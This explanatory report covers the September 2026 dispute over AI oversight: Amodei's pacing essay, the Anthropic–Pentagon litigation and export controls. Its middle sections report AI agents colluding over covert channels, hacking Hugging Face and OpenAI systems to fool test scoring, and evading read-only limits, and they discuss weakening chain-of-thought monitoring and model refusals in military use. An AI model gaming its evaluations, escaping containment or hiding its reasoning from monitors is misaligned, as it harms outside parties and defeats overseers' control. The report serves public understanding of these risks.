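# Tech leaders' September 2026 calls for AI oversight and Trump's rejection of them

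## The people, the companies and US rules on AI before September 2026

The September 2026 dispute over artificial intelligence (AI) oversight set the heads of several leading AI companies against US President Donald Trump. It began on Saturday, 12 September, when Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay calling for slower development of AI. Other technology leaders backed much of what he wrote. By Monday Trump had dismissed the fear of AI destroying humanity as "a HOAX" and said there was a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centers, according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026). Trump had scrapped the previous administration's main order on AI on his first day back in office, and his officials had been fighting Anthropic in court since March.

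### The people and the terms

Amodei is chief executive of Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes the Claude models. He founded it in 2021 with other former OpenAI staff. Sam Altman runs OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg were among the founders of DeepMind, a London laboratory that Google bought in 2014. Hassabis is now chief executive of Google DeepMind, and Legg is its chief AGI scientist. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match people at most mental work. Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI, started a rival called xAI in 2023. His rocket company SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026, and the AI business is now called SpaceXAI.

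All four companies build frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. Much of the alarm in 2026 concerned what such models do as agents. Unlike a chatbot, which only answers, an AI agent carries out a task over many steps by using software tools, alone or with other agents. Alignment, which nobody can yet guarantee, means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California recorded as undisputed in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) that models can depart from their trainers' goals, and that the risk grows when they act with little human supervision.

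Two more terms recur in the companies' proposals. An independent evaluator is an outside body, such as the nonprofit METR, that tests AI models and checks a company's safety practices, so that the public does not have to rely on the company's own account. Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems help build more capable AI systems, which then help build the next ones. If each round is faster than the last, people have less and less time to test each new system.

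All sides use the looser term "guardrails", which can mean a safety filter in a product, a contract clause or a law. In the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, it mostly meant contract terms.

### Federal policy from January 2025

President Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), required developers of the most powerful models to share their safety test results with the government. Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025. His AI Action Plan that July called for cutting burdensome rules. In December he told the Commerce Department to list state AI laws it considered too onerous, and raised the possibility of using federal grants to pressure states that enforced them.

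Trump did not sign his own fuller order on AI until 2 June 2026. He had planned to sign an earlier version in May but called off the ceremony at the last minute, reportedly after several technology executives objected. "I didn't like certain aspects of it," he told reporters, as quoted in SiliconANGLE's *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order* (2026). According to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), the May draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a new model before the developer released it to other trusted partners. Some industry officials wanted 14 days, and the signed order gives the government up to 30.

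The signed text, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), assigns nearly every duty to federal agencies. Trump gave the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security 30 days to prioritize defending military and civilian government computer systems. The Treasury had the same 30 days to form a clearinghouse in which officials, AI companies and critical infrastructure operators would look for software flaws together and coordinate repairs. The Attorney General is to give priority to prosecuting, under existing fraud and hacking laws, people who use AI to break into computers.

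The part about frontier models gave the agencies 60 days to build a classified test of models' "advanced cyber capabilities" and to design a voluntary framework for developers. The director of the National Security Agency uses the test to decide which models are "covered frontier models". The threshold concerns only cyber capability, so a model would not qualify for being able to help someone make a pathogen or for escaping its developer's control. Under the framework, a company may ask whether its model is covered, give the government those 30 days of access, and work with officials to choose the trusted partners who get the model early.

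The order puts developers under no obligation, so no agency enforces it against them. Trump expressly ruled out reading it as authority for a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, describes the order as requiring a 30-day review window, though it stresses elsewhere that the scheme is voluntary. 高 treats the June order as a sharp turn away from deregulation. The law firm Lathrop GPM reads it as building on the December order and restating the administration's view that excessive regulation must not stifle innovation. The order's wording, taken alone, better supports the law firm's reading.

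Officials' actions that summer fit 高's reading better. The framework met its 1 August deadline, but the White House would not disclose its contents or who had seen it, as Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done*. On 4 August, representatives of more than ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Nvidia, went to the White House to review it. According to 高, it applies for now only to closed models, which the public cannot download. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick share the work on it, and no one is in sole charge. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, two days before Amodei's essay, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). A further executive order and an accord with the industry followed on 29 September,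 as Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*.

Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University whom 高 quotes, calls the arrangement a system of soft compliance, in which a developer has no real room to refuse once the White House decides that its model threatens national security. Two events in June support Ji's view. At the government's request, OpenAI limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 models to a few trusted partners, and officials approved access case by case. The Commerce Department used export law to force two Anthropic models offline. Five Democratic senators wrote to the White House to question the basis for the action against Anthropic and to ask for public standards, set in law, to replace changing instructions from the executive branch.

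### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic's troubles with the administration began with a military contract. US defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms allowed the military many uses, including offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

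In the fall of 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two on autonomous warfare and surveillance. In months of emails with Under Secretary Emil Michael, Amodei argued that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the harm a mistake could do. He also argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth objected on principle to a supplier setting any limits. At a meeting on 24 February 2026 he called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that no vendor would hold a veto over the department. He gave the company until 5:00 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk or might invoke the Defense Production Act, a law for compelling companies to supply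 what national security needs.

Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon Trump attacked the "Leftwing nut jobs at Anthropic" on his platform Truth Social and ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology, giving the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth accused Anthropic of "arrogance and betrayal", announced the supply-chain designation and barred military contractors from any commercial dealings with the company, including work unrelated to defense.

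Hegseth's formal designations, dated 3 March, rested on two statutes, so the dispute has run through two courts. Section 3252 defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that an adversary may sabotage or subvert a national security system. Anthropic challenged the designation under that statute, along with Trump's and Hegseth's orders, before Judge Lin in San Francisco. Challenges under the other statute, a 2018 law on federal purchasing, go directly to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit. Anthropic filed there on 9 March, as Hickey (2026) set out in *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination*.

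The early rulings were split. On 26 March, Lin blocked the section 3252 designation and Trump's ban while the case continued, Fortune (2026) reported. On 8 April, the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the other designation, in an order reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). The appeals judges weighed limited financial harm to one company against having courts manage military procurement "during an active military conflict", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case history, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

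In her final ruling, on 27 August, Lin found that the administration had punished Anthropic for its public criticism, in breach of the First Amendment, and had denied the company a hearing before acting. Michael had justified the designation in a four-page memorandum, which warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude in the middle of a military operation. But undisputed evidence showed that Anthropic cannot access a model once the Pentagon has deployed it. Michael had also weakened the government's case by emailing Amodei about the contract on 4 March, a day after the designation, to say "I think we are very close here." Lin accepted that the Pentagon may choose any supplier it likes. The government said it would appeal, according to The Next Web's *US judge strikes down Pentagon blacklist of Anthropic as illegal retaliation*.

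### Export controls, and "back on the right side"

The Commerce Department had a separate dispute with Anthropic. On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed his order, Lutnick sent the company a letter requiring a license before it exported or transferred its Mythos and Fable models. Officials feared that malicious users would get around the safeguards and use the models for hacking. The rule covered access by any foreign person, including those on Anthropic's staff. In *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the law firm Mayer Brown called the step unprecedented. Anthropic took both models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, offline, though press accounts sometimes mention a ban on one model. A company that serves customers over the internet cannot easily tell which of them are foreign nationals, which is probably why the export limit led to a general shutdown. The department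 withdrew the directive on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5*. In September, Trump argued that he already had enough control over AI and named Anthropic as a company that his administration had stopped from doing harm.

Tom Brown, a co-founder of Anthropic, did much of the work to repair relations through repeated conversations with Lutnick and Cairncross. When an interviewer asked Lutnick on 1 September whether he trusted Amodei, he answered, "They've done what we asked. They're back on the right side" (Axios, *Lutnick*, 2026). The next day Lutnick introduced Brown to ministers at a G20 meeting in North Carolina, where Brown praised a recent post by Trump in favor of data centers.

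Lutnick did not speak for the Pentagon. On 3 September Michael wrote on X that Anthropic "is still a designated Supply Chain Risk" (Deccan Chronicle, *Pentagon Says Its Anthropic Ban Is On, Despite Lutnick Remarks*, 2026). Lin had struck down only the section 3252 designation, so Michael was right at least about the designation before the D.C. Circuit. When Amodei published his essay nine days later, Anthropic was on good terms with the Commerce Department but still in litigation with the Pentagon.

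The D.C. Circuit upheld Anthropic's designation on 25 September by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas, for the majority, took seriously the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Lin had found no basis for a different concern, that Anthropic would sabotage its own product. A model can also refuse a task because of how it was trained, without anyone at the company intervening. Something like this happened in 2025, when the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The episode shows that Katsas's worry had some basis, but it is weak support for a blacklisting, because Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem and the Pentagon used a version with fewer restrictions.

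Anthropic has asked the D.C. Circuit to reconsider, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The full court had not decided by 20 November whether to rehear the case. Morse (2026) thinks it probably will, because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

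## June to early September 2026: warnings from inside the AI companies

At the start of 2026, Amodei did not believe that anyone could slow AI by much. On 26 January he published *The Adolescence of Technology*, a 20,000-word essay on the dangers of AI. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, recommended it more for its remedies than for its warnings, but slowing down was barely among those remedies. Amodei (2026) wrote that stopping "or even substantially slowing the technology is fundamentally untenable". He argued that the recipe, data plus a great deal of computing power, was so simple that if one company held back, others would build powerful AI nearly as fast. If every company in the democracies held back, authoritarian states would carry on, and he saw no way to enforce a deal with them.

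Amodei did allow for a "slight moderation", in which democracies could deny autocracies chips and chip-making equipment and spend the resulting lead, a few years at most, on building AI more carefully. Laws and industry standards would manage the race among their own companies. For the time being he wanted only limited rules, and much stronger action would depend on "stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger than we have today".

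The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, objected that Amodei did not even discuss building the capacity to slow down in case it was needed. Harlan Stewart, whom Mowshowitz quotes, noted that Anthropic had since reversed the burden of proof. In 2023 the company wrote that it should act as if AI might prove very hard to make safe until it had enough evidence otherwise. The comparison is a little unfair, since the 2023 passage concerned Anthropic's own conduct and Amodei's caution in January was mostly about what governments should impose on everyone. But Stewart was right that the company now wanted proof of danger before it would support drastic steps.

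By June, Amodei thought much of the proof of AI's risks had arrived. "The risks are clearly here," he wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. His main example was Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that had shown how seriously frontier models could threaten computer security. He expected biological risks to follow, and perhaps soon afterwards serious risks from AI acting on its own. Until then, Anthropic had mostly supported laws requiring companies to disclose their safety procedures and test results, because Amodei feared that stricter rules written too early would miss the real dangers. He now wanted the United States to regulate frontier models roughly as the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft.

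Under the proposal, a qualified outside body would have to test every model trained with more than a set amount of computing power. Either a government agency or private testers under government inspection could do this. They would look for four dangers: hacking, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. If the results showed an unacceptable risk, the government could block the model's release. Amodei, whose company the administration had blacklisted in March, wanted to limit that power to the four dangers and protect it against political favoritism. Companies would also have to guard their models against theft and report safety incidents promptly.

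Amodei welcomed Trump's order of 2 June as an incremental step, but he wanted the kind of mandatory approval that the order expressly did not create. Under his proposal, the government could keep an unsafe model off the market, but he was not yet asking for limits on how fast companies could build the next one. He thought that AI might "perhaps relatively soon" come to resemble weapons-grade nuclear material more than aircraft, and that governments might then need harsher measures, but he preferred to lay the foundations for those measures and wait to impose them.

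### "Pacing the Frontier"

Anthropic also published research in June on how much of its own work AI was doing. Claude was writing the large majority of the code added to the company's codebase, according to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026), and Anthropic warned that the world had no tools for deliberately pacing this process if it kept compounding. Pacing means limiting how fast AI capabilities improve so that safety work can keep up, which need not mean stopping completely.

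On Tuesday, 28 July, more than 1,200 employees of the leading AI companies issued a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It says the companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. If they are right, capabilities might improve faster than anyone could understand or control the results. Society might then want to slow development, but competition discourages any company or country from doing so alone. The signatories therefore asked the US government to back an international effort to create tools, both technical and for governance, that would let society "deliberately pace the frontier" as AI research becomes automated.

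Amodei signed, as did his co-founders Jared Kaplan, Jack Clark, Chris Olah and Benjamin Mann. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and its chief research officer, Mark Chen, also signed, along with Shane Legg of Google DeepMind and Shengjia Zhao, Meta's chief AI scientist. So did two former OpenAI leaders, Ilya Sutskever, now at Safe Superintelligence, and John Schulman, now at Thinking Machines. By 19 September the total had reached 1,386, so fewer than 200 people had signed since the launch, even though alarm had grown considerably in those weeks.

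The signatories were not yet asking any company to slow down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, had talked to many of them and told Nolan that "they don't want a pause" but did want the option of one, supported by a third party. Outside experts told Nolan that the companies would turn to government for this because a company that slows down needs some assurance that its rivals have done the same, and only a neutral body can check. Some had in mind an agreement with China like those on nuclear arms control.

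Nolan found the wording careful and slightly vague, which probably helped attract so many names. The signatories differed considerably in the comments they attached in a personal capacity. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that "to survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race." Schulman signed to make it common knowledge that coordination might be needed, and he hoped companies would start designing the mechanisms before the government got involved. Sutskever thought pacing could work only internationally and that a badly designed version might make things worse.

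Amodei's signature can be reconciled with his January essay. In January he called a slowdown untenable largely because nobody could enforce it, and in July he asked for the means to enforce one. Mowshowitz had earlier criticized him for leaving out that capacity.

### The attack on Hugging Face

A week before the statement, OpenAI had disclosed that its own models had attacked Hugging Face, which runs an online platform where developers share AI models and datasets. On 16 July, Hugging Face announced that an intruder had broken into part of its systems. It said the attack "was driven, end to end, by an autonomous AI agent system" (quoted in OODA Loop, *Security incident disclosure*, 2026). On 20 July, OpenAI connected the attack to its own tests, and it said so publicly the next day. Altman called it "a significant security incident" (quoted in Fatimah, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue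 and hacked startup*, 2026). In its first account, OpenAI (2026) called it unprecedented.

OpenAI had given tens of thousands of agents a very difficult test of hacking ability and had meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). About 700 then took part in the attack. They divided the work among themselves, and some agents assigned jobs to others in what Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) described as a sprawling hierarchy.

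Nobody had told the agents to attack anyone. They were trying to cheat on the test, often because a flaw in it had left them with unsolvable tasks. OpenAI at first said that they broke into Hugging Face to find the answers. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automated scoring worked so they could fool it. Both explanations raise the same alignment problem, because agents joined the attack after recognizing that it was outside their assigned task. The attack gained them nothing, because OpenAI's scoring did not include the check they were trying to get around.

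The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data and several credentials. Between 13 and 19 July they turned to OpenAI's own network and gained full control of a research cluster, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). OpenAI reported no effect on its customers' data or its products. The company had missed chances to prevent the attack. In late May, one of its teams had seen agents leaving messages and reaching the internet without permission, but the leaders who handled a related security incident in early July did not know what those messages meant. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) identified several such signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on.

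After the attack, Hugging Face hired outside forensic specialists and notified law enforcement, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). It had detected and contained the intrusion before learning of OpenAI's part in it. OpenAI ran its own inquiry with advisers including the security company CrowdStrike. It also invited Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of the evaluator METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety group, who spent six days on its premises. The newsletter Platformer pointed out that US law required neither the outside review nor the level of detail that OpenAI published.

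The outside review is the best evidence on what the agents did, but it had limits, most of which Wijk and colleagues described themselves. They studied mainly the week from 7 to 13 July and did not examine the later break-in at OpenAI, the company's handling of the affair or its planned repairs. They left much of the reading of more than a thousand very long transcripts to AI agents that were often unreliable. METR took no payment, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000, for its experiments. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report. The investigators also admitted that they had weighed the risk of discouraging other companies from inviting outside reviewers. They stood by their conclusions and wrote that they had disclosed any removal of information important to those conclusions.

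OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot" for itself and the world. It locked away the internal model mainly responsible, delayed its largest training runs and promised to pace capabilities "when needed" to keep its safeguards ahead of the risks. One of the outside investigators wrote in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence that it might be the last such warning. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argued instead that no company working in secret would solve AI safety and that every defender should have broad access to AI. His staff had used open-source models to reconstruct the attack. Delangue's point is a difficulty for anyone who wants to restrict the strongest models, because the companies those models might attack also need good models to defend themselves.

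The attack also exposed a gap in the rules under discussion. OpenAI never intended to release the model that did most of the damage, but the 30 days of early government access in Trump's June order and the power to block releases that Amodei wanted both concern models headed for release. Amodei's mandatory tests might have covered an internal model, depending on when companies had to run them, but this attack happened during a test. Several outside experts told Nolan that OpenAI might have crossed the "critical" threshold in its own safety policy, at which it had pledged to pause development until it had better controls. As of 29 July, OpenAI had not confirmed whether it had crossed that threshold.

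About a week after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic announced that its models had also broken out of tests and entered real computer systems. Both companies said they were pausing some evaluations while they added monitoring and other safeguards (Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*).

### The week before Amodei's essay

The pauses were short. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) reported that on 28 August, two days after publishing its findings on Hugging Face, OpenAI began training a model that it described as significantly more powerful than anything it had released. On 3 September, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, then its most capable public model. *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Axios, 2026) described an "existential debate" inside the company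 over how far and how fast it could safely go.

Pachocki made his side of that debate public on Sunday, 6 September. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to "continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". Scaling means training models with ever more computing power, which he considers the main source of progress.

Pachocki argued that researchers have to monitor models because current training makes them behave well in most cases, but researchers cannot be sure how they will act in situations unlike those they were trained on. OpenAI's main method is to read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out while working on a problem. Pachocki reported that this method was becoming less dependable. Models increasingly mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems, are getting better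 at manipulating their own reasoning, and can solve harder problems without writing any of it down.

Pachocki thought the strongest argument for training much smarter models quickly was the need to defend against other people's AI, but he would not let it become "an excuse for recklessness". He wanted safety standards that companies must meet before they continue development, enforced by auditors, government agencies or international bodies. Until those existed, he hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common. These proposals went further than Amodei's June plan, which would have let the government block a release, and further than the July signatories, who had asked only for tools to use later.

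Pachocki set no date, however, and "for much longer" allows a good deal more scaling. He also wrote that OpenAI would keep directing its research toward recursive self-improvement because he saw no other way to stay at the frontier. The same Sunday, OpenAI reported that AI agents were doing 3.1 days of work for every day of human work in its research organization, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. In *Pacing consensus*, the writer Robin Sloan (2026) was struck that even people at the top of the industry were starting to agree on a slowdown. He expected the international coordination between governments that Pachocki called for to be the hard part.

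Two days later, on Tuesday, 8 September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. Coxon, who was 27, had spent three years researching how to train models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote on X. He accused both of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He thought that OpenAI's staff had not absorbed what was at stake, and that Anthropic's staff had but were trying to build superintelligence first because they trusted no rival to be as careful. He considered the safety work at both companies inadequate given the pressure on the people doing it, though, as The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* notes, he did not call it fake.

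His post had more than 115 million views by the next day, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Coxon told Axios that he had left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, which makes it hard to accuse him of talking up the company's value. That suspicion was natural at the time because Anthropic had filed confidentially in June to sell shares to the public, at a valuation that might approach $2 trillion, and OpenAI was preparing its own offering.

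Two senior researchers who remained at Anthropic publicly backed parts of what Coxon said. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science work, put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10 percent. He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence, an AI far beyond human ability, and was not clearly on track to get one. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team and said he was speaking only for himself, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". He said companies kept building anyway because of commercial pressure and the fear of less responsible competitors.

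Hubinger's figure is a personal judgment that no experiment could confirm. Such estimates were not new, and Nolan compared Hubinger's with a 2022 survey in which the typical machine learning researcher gave a 10 percent chance of human extinction, or something similarly severe, from losing control of advanced AI. Hubinger and Marks were better placed to judge the state of alignment research at their own company, and both described a problem that Anthropic did not know how to solve.

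## 12 September: Dario Amodei's essay and its three-step plan

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published four days after Coxon resigned, Amodei (2026) asked the whole AI industry, including his own company, to slow down. He wrote that companies "must slow the pace" at which they make their models more capable, adding that progress would still seem fast. In January he had thought a substantial slowdown untenable, and in July he had signed a statement calling only for the tools to bring one about. On the question of speed, the essay was "a real reversal", as Ball (2026) called it in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*.

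### The argument for slowing down

Amodei opens with the harm a delay would do. He believes AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years, and he recalls that his father died of a disease only a few years before a cure arrived. If he is right about the benefits, slower progress means some people will die who might have lived, so he has to show that going too fast is likely to do more harm than slowing down.

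His argument starts from the claim that AI has been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because AI systems increasingly help to build their successors. He thinks this recursive self-improvement could outrun people's ability to understand and control the results, and that companies should pursue it "very carefully, if at all". In support, he links to Pachocki's essay of the previous Sunday and to Anthropic's own account of the process. The figures companies had published by then, such as OpenAI's 3.1 days of agent work for each day of human work, measure how much work AI does inside the companies. They are weaker evidence of how much faster the models are improving, because agents can take over most of the coding while another part of the research still limits the pace. Outsiders could not easily check the rate of improvement, since the companies hold the data.

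Amodei's next premise is that AI agents already act against their developers' intentions. He relies mainly on the Hugging Face attack, in which he says the agents behaved like a "fanatically devoted collective", attacking targets nobody had given them and sacrificing themselves for the group. The sacrifice was modest. Franzen (2026) explains in *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could ‘take over the entire Internet’* that METR found agents running experiments that put their own test scores at risk because the results might help the others. Amodei warns against treating the attack as one company's failure. Less severe incidents had happened elsewhere, including at Anthropic, and he wants every frontier company to act as though the attack had happened to it.

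By the time he wrote, there was more evidence of this kind about OpenAI. Its agents had earlier taken over a largely dormant German programmers' wiki, where they left roughly 18,000 posts under more than 3,700 identities and traded tips on getting around restrictions. The agents were supposed to have read-only access to the internet, but the wiki accepted changes through the kind of web request their environment allowed. According to Franzen, researchers had since found at least ten more websites that OpenAI's agents had used to communicate without permission. These cases make it hard to call the July attack a freak event, but they are weaker evidence about the rest of the industry than Anthropic's own disclosures.

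Amodei then argues that safety work is falling behind and that extra time would let it catch up. *Anthropic's AI apocalypse warning is much too weak* (Olson, 2026) quotes his admission that researchers have made sense of just "a tiny fraction" of a model's inner workings. He still rejects the 2023 open letter that called for a pause on giant AI experiments, because the models of that year could not act coherently as agents or carry out serious deception or hacking. Studying their alignment, he writes, would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models do show the behavior that worries him, so researchers can learn from them. He believes that if companies spent "even an extra year or two" on alignment before models reach critical levels of capability, they could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

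Much of the argument depends on that last belief. Someone could accept that AI is speeding up and that agents misbehave, and still think that a year or two is far too short or that companies would waste it. Amodei's comparison with bacteria gives a good reason to think a pause is more useful in 2026 than it was in 2023, but how much more is a judgment about research that nobody has done yet.

He also says that pacing does not mean halting training or technical progress. Companies would take "adequate time" to align and safeguard their models, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. The length of any delay depends largely on what "adequate" means. A company might have to hold back its next model for years if it means as long as the work needs, or for only a few more weeks of testing, which competitors would hardly notice.

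### The three steps

Amodei does not insist on taking his steps strictly in order, and he expects some to be much harder than others. He asks companies to let in outside evaluators, agree on safety standards and limit how fast they advance. He asks governments to make the other frontier companies match Anthropic in letting in evaluators, legally support agreements between competitors, and negotiate with authoritarian states. Anthropic's only commitment that day was to let in evaluators, which it could do without anyone else's agreement.

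Under this first step, each frontier company would give a team of outside evaluators, such as METR, ongoing "employee-like access". The evaluators would check whether the company follows its own safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of finished models and of the training that produces them. According to *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026), Anthropic's evaluators would stay permanently, see whatever its in-house risk assessors see, and publish their findings without needing its approval.

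Anthropic already publishes reports hundreds of pages long on its models. Ball highlighted Amodei's admission that, in these reports, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Evaluators with wide access inside the company could look for what it had left out.

They could also examine models earlier. Until recently, outside testers often received a model only shortly before its release. Apollo Research, an organization that tests whether AI models secretly work against their developers, argued at the end of September that such late testing could not have caught the Hugging Face attack. Apollo's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that a misaligned model can do damage inside a company long before the public sees it, and that much of the risk depends on the company's own practices, such as whether it monitors every use of a model.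 Apollo hoped to become an embedded evaluator itself, so it had an interest in the idea. But the July attack supports its argument, because it was mainly the work of a model never meant for release.

This step does not pause or slow training. Franzen noted that day that Anthropic was not "reducing the rate of its own training runs". Amodei values embedded evaluators because rivals could rely on them to verify a later promise to slow down. Anthropic started giving a METR team this access in October, according to its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). A delay in Anthropic's own training became public only on 30 November, according to Lotz (2026), *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

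Amodei does not say what should happen when evaluators find something bad. He describes their role as verifying, reporting and helping to assess, and gives them no power to stop a test or a training run. Access alone might not have been enough at OpenAI, whose own staff had noticed warning signs weeks before the attack. An outside team charged with reporting incidents might have done better, but it would still have had to persuade OpenAI's managers to act.

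Amodei compares his evaluators to bank supervisors, some of whom work alongside a bank's employees. The comparison annoyed Dave Karpf, who often dissects technology executives' manifestos. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes the dangers worse, but asked whether the industry should be allowed to police itself. In a newsletter post, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he added that bank regulators are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties. This is a sound objection to Anthropic's voluntary commitment, but it applies less to the full proposal, because Amodei wants governments to make access compulsory at the other companies. Even then, a law requiring access would not specify what a company must do after a bad report. Amodei's June proposal to let the government block the release of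 dangerous models would partly address this, but it would not cover models that a company uses only internally.

Other critics doubted METR itself. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argued that it is not, because it has too few staff, Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has there, and METR is too close to the people it would be judging. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research center that hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to withdraw if the rules for accountants applied.

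Gyges also said that the proposal looks like an attempt to evade oversight. This seems unlikely, because no US law required Anthropic to let METR in, so a company that wanted less scrutiny could have kept it out. The complaints about staffing and authority are harder to answer, and evaluators partly share them. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) welcomes the companies' commitments but warns that they "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on development decisions.

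The second step would slow development. Frontier companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress". Amodei notes that some of this coordination is legally difficult and will need government support. The main obstacle in the United States is antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors, and he asks the government for a narrow waiver.

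He does not specify how this step would be measured. Companies could limit the computing power used in a training run, set a minimum time between models, or limit the share of AI research done by AI. A limit on computing power would most constrain the companies with the most chips, while a minimum time between models would favor a company that was already ahead. The word "unchecked" is also ambiguous, because it might allow a company to advance as fast as it likes as long as evaluators have examined each model along the way.

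At the end of November, Amodei (2026) added more detail in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, sketching a law that would require risk assessments, testing and embedded evaluators. It would also set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pace the frontier more generally. By then he was looking to legislation for much of what he had first described as coordination among companies.

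In the third step, the United States and other democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments "to the extent this is possible", while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance. This mostly means China, which Amodei named when he restated the step in November. He wanted the United States to pursue cooperation with China on AI safety while keeping its export controls. The main argument against his whole plan became that China might not cooperate, and might overtake the United States in the meantime.

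According to Nolan, Amodei would begin with deals that suit every side, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. This is a sensible place to start because no government gains much by refusing such a ban. But it would restrict only one use of AI and would not slow development. To slow frontier development, the two countries would later have to agree to limit training itself, and they would then need a way to inspect each other's data centers or detect large training runs from outside.

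### The forecast about the internet

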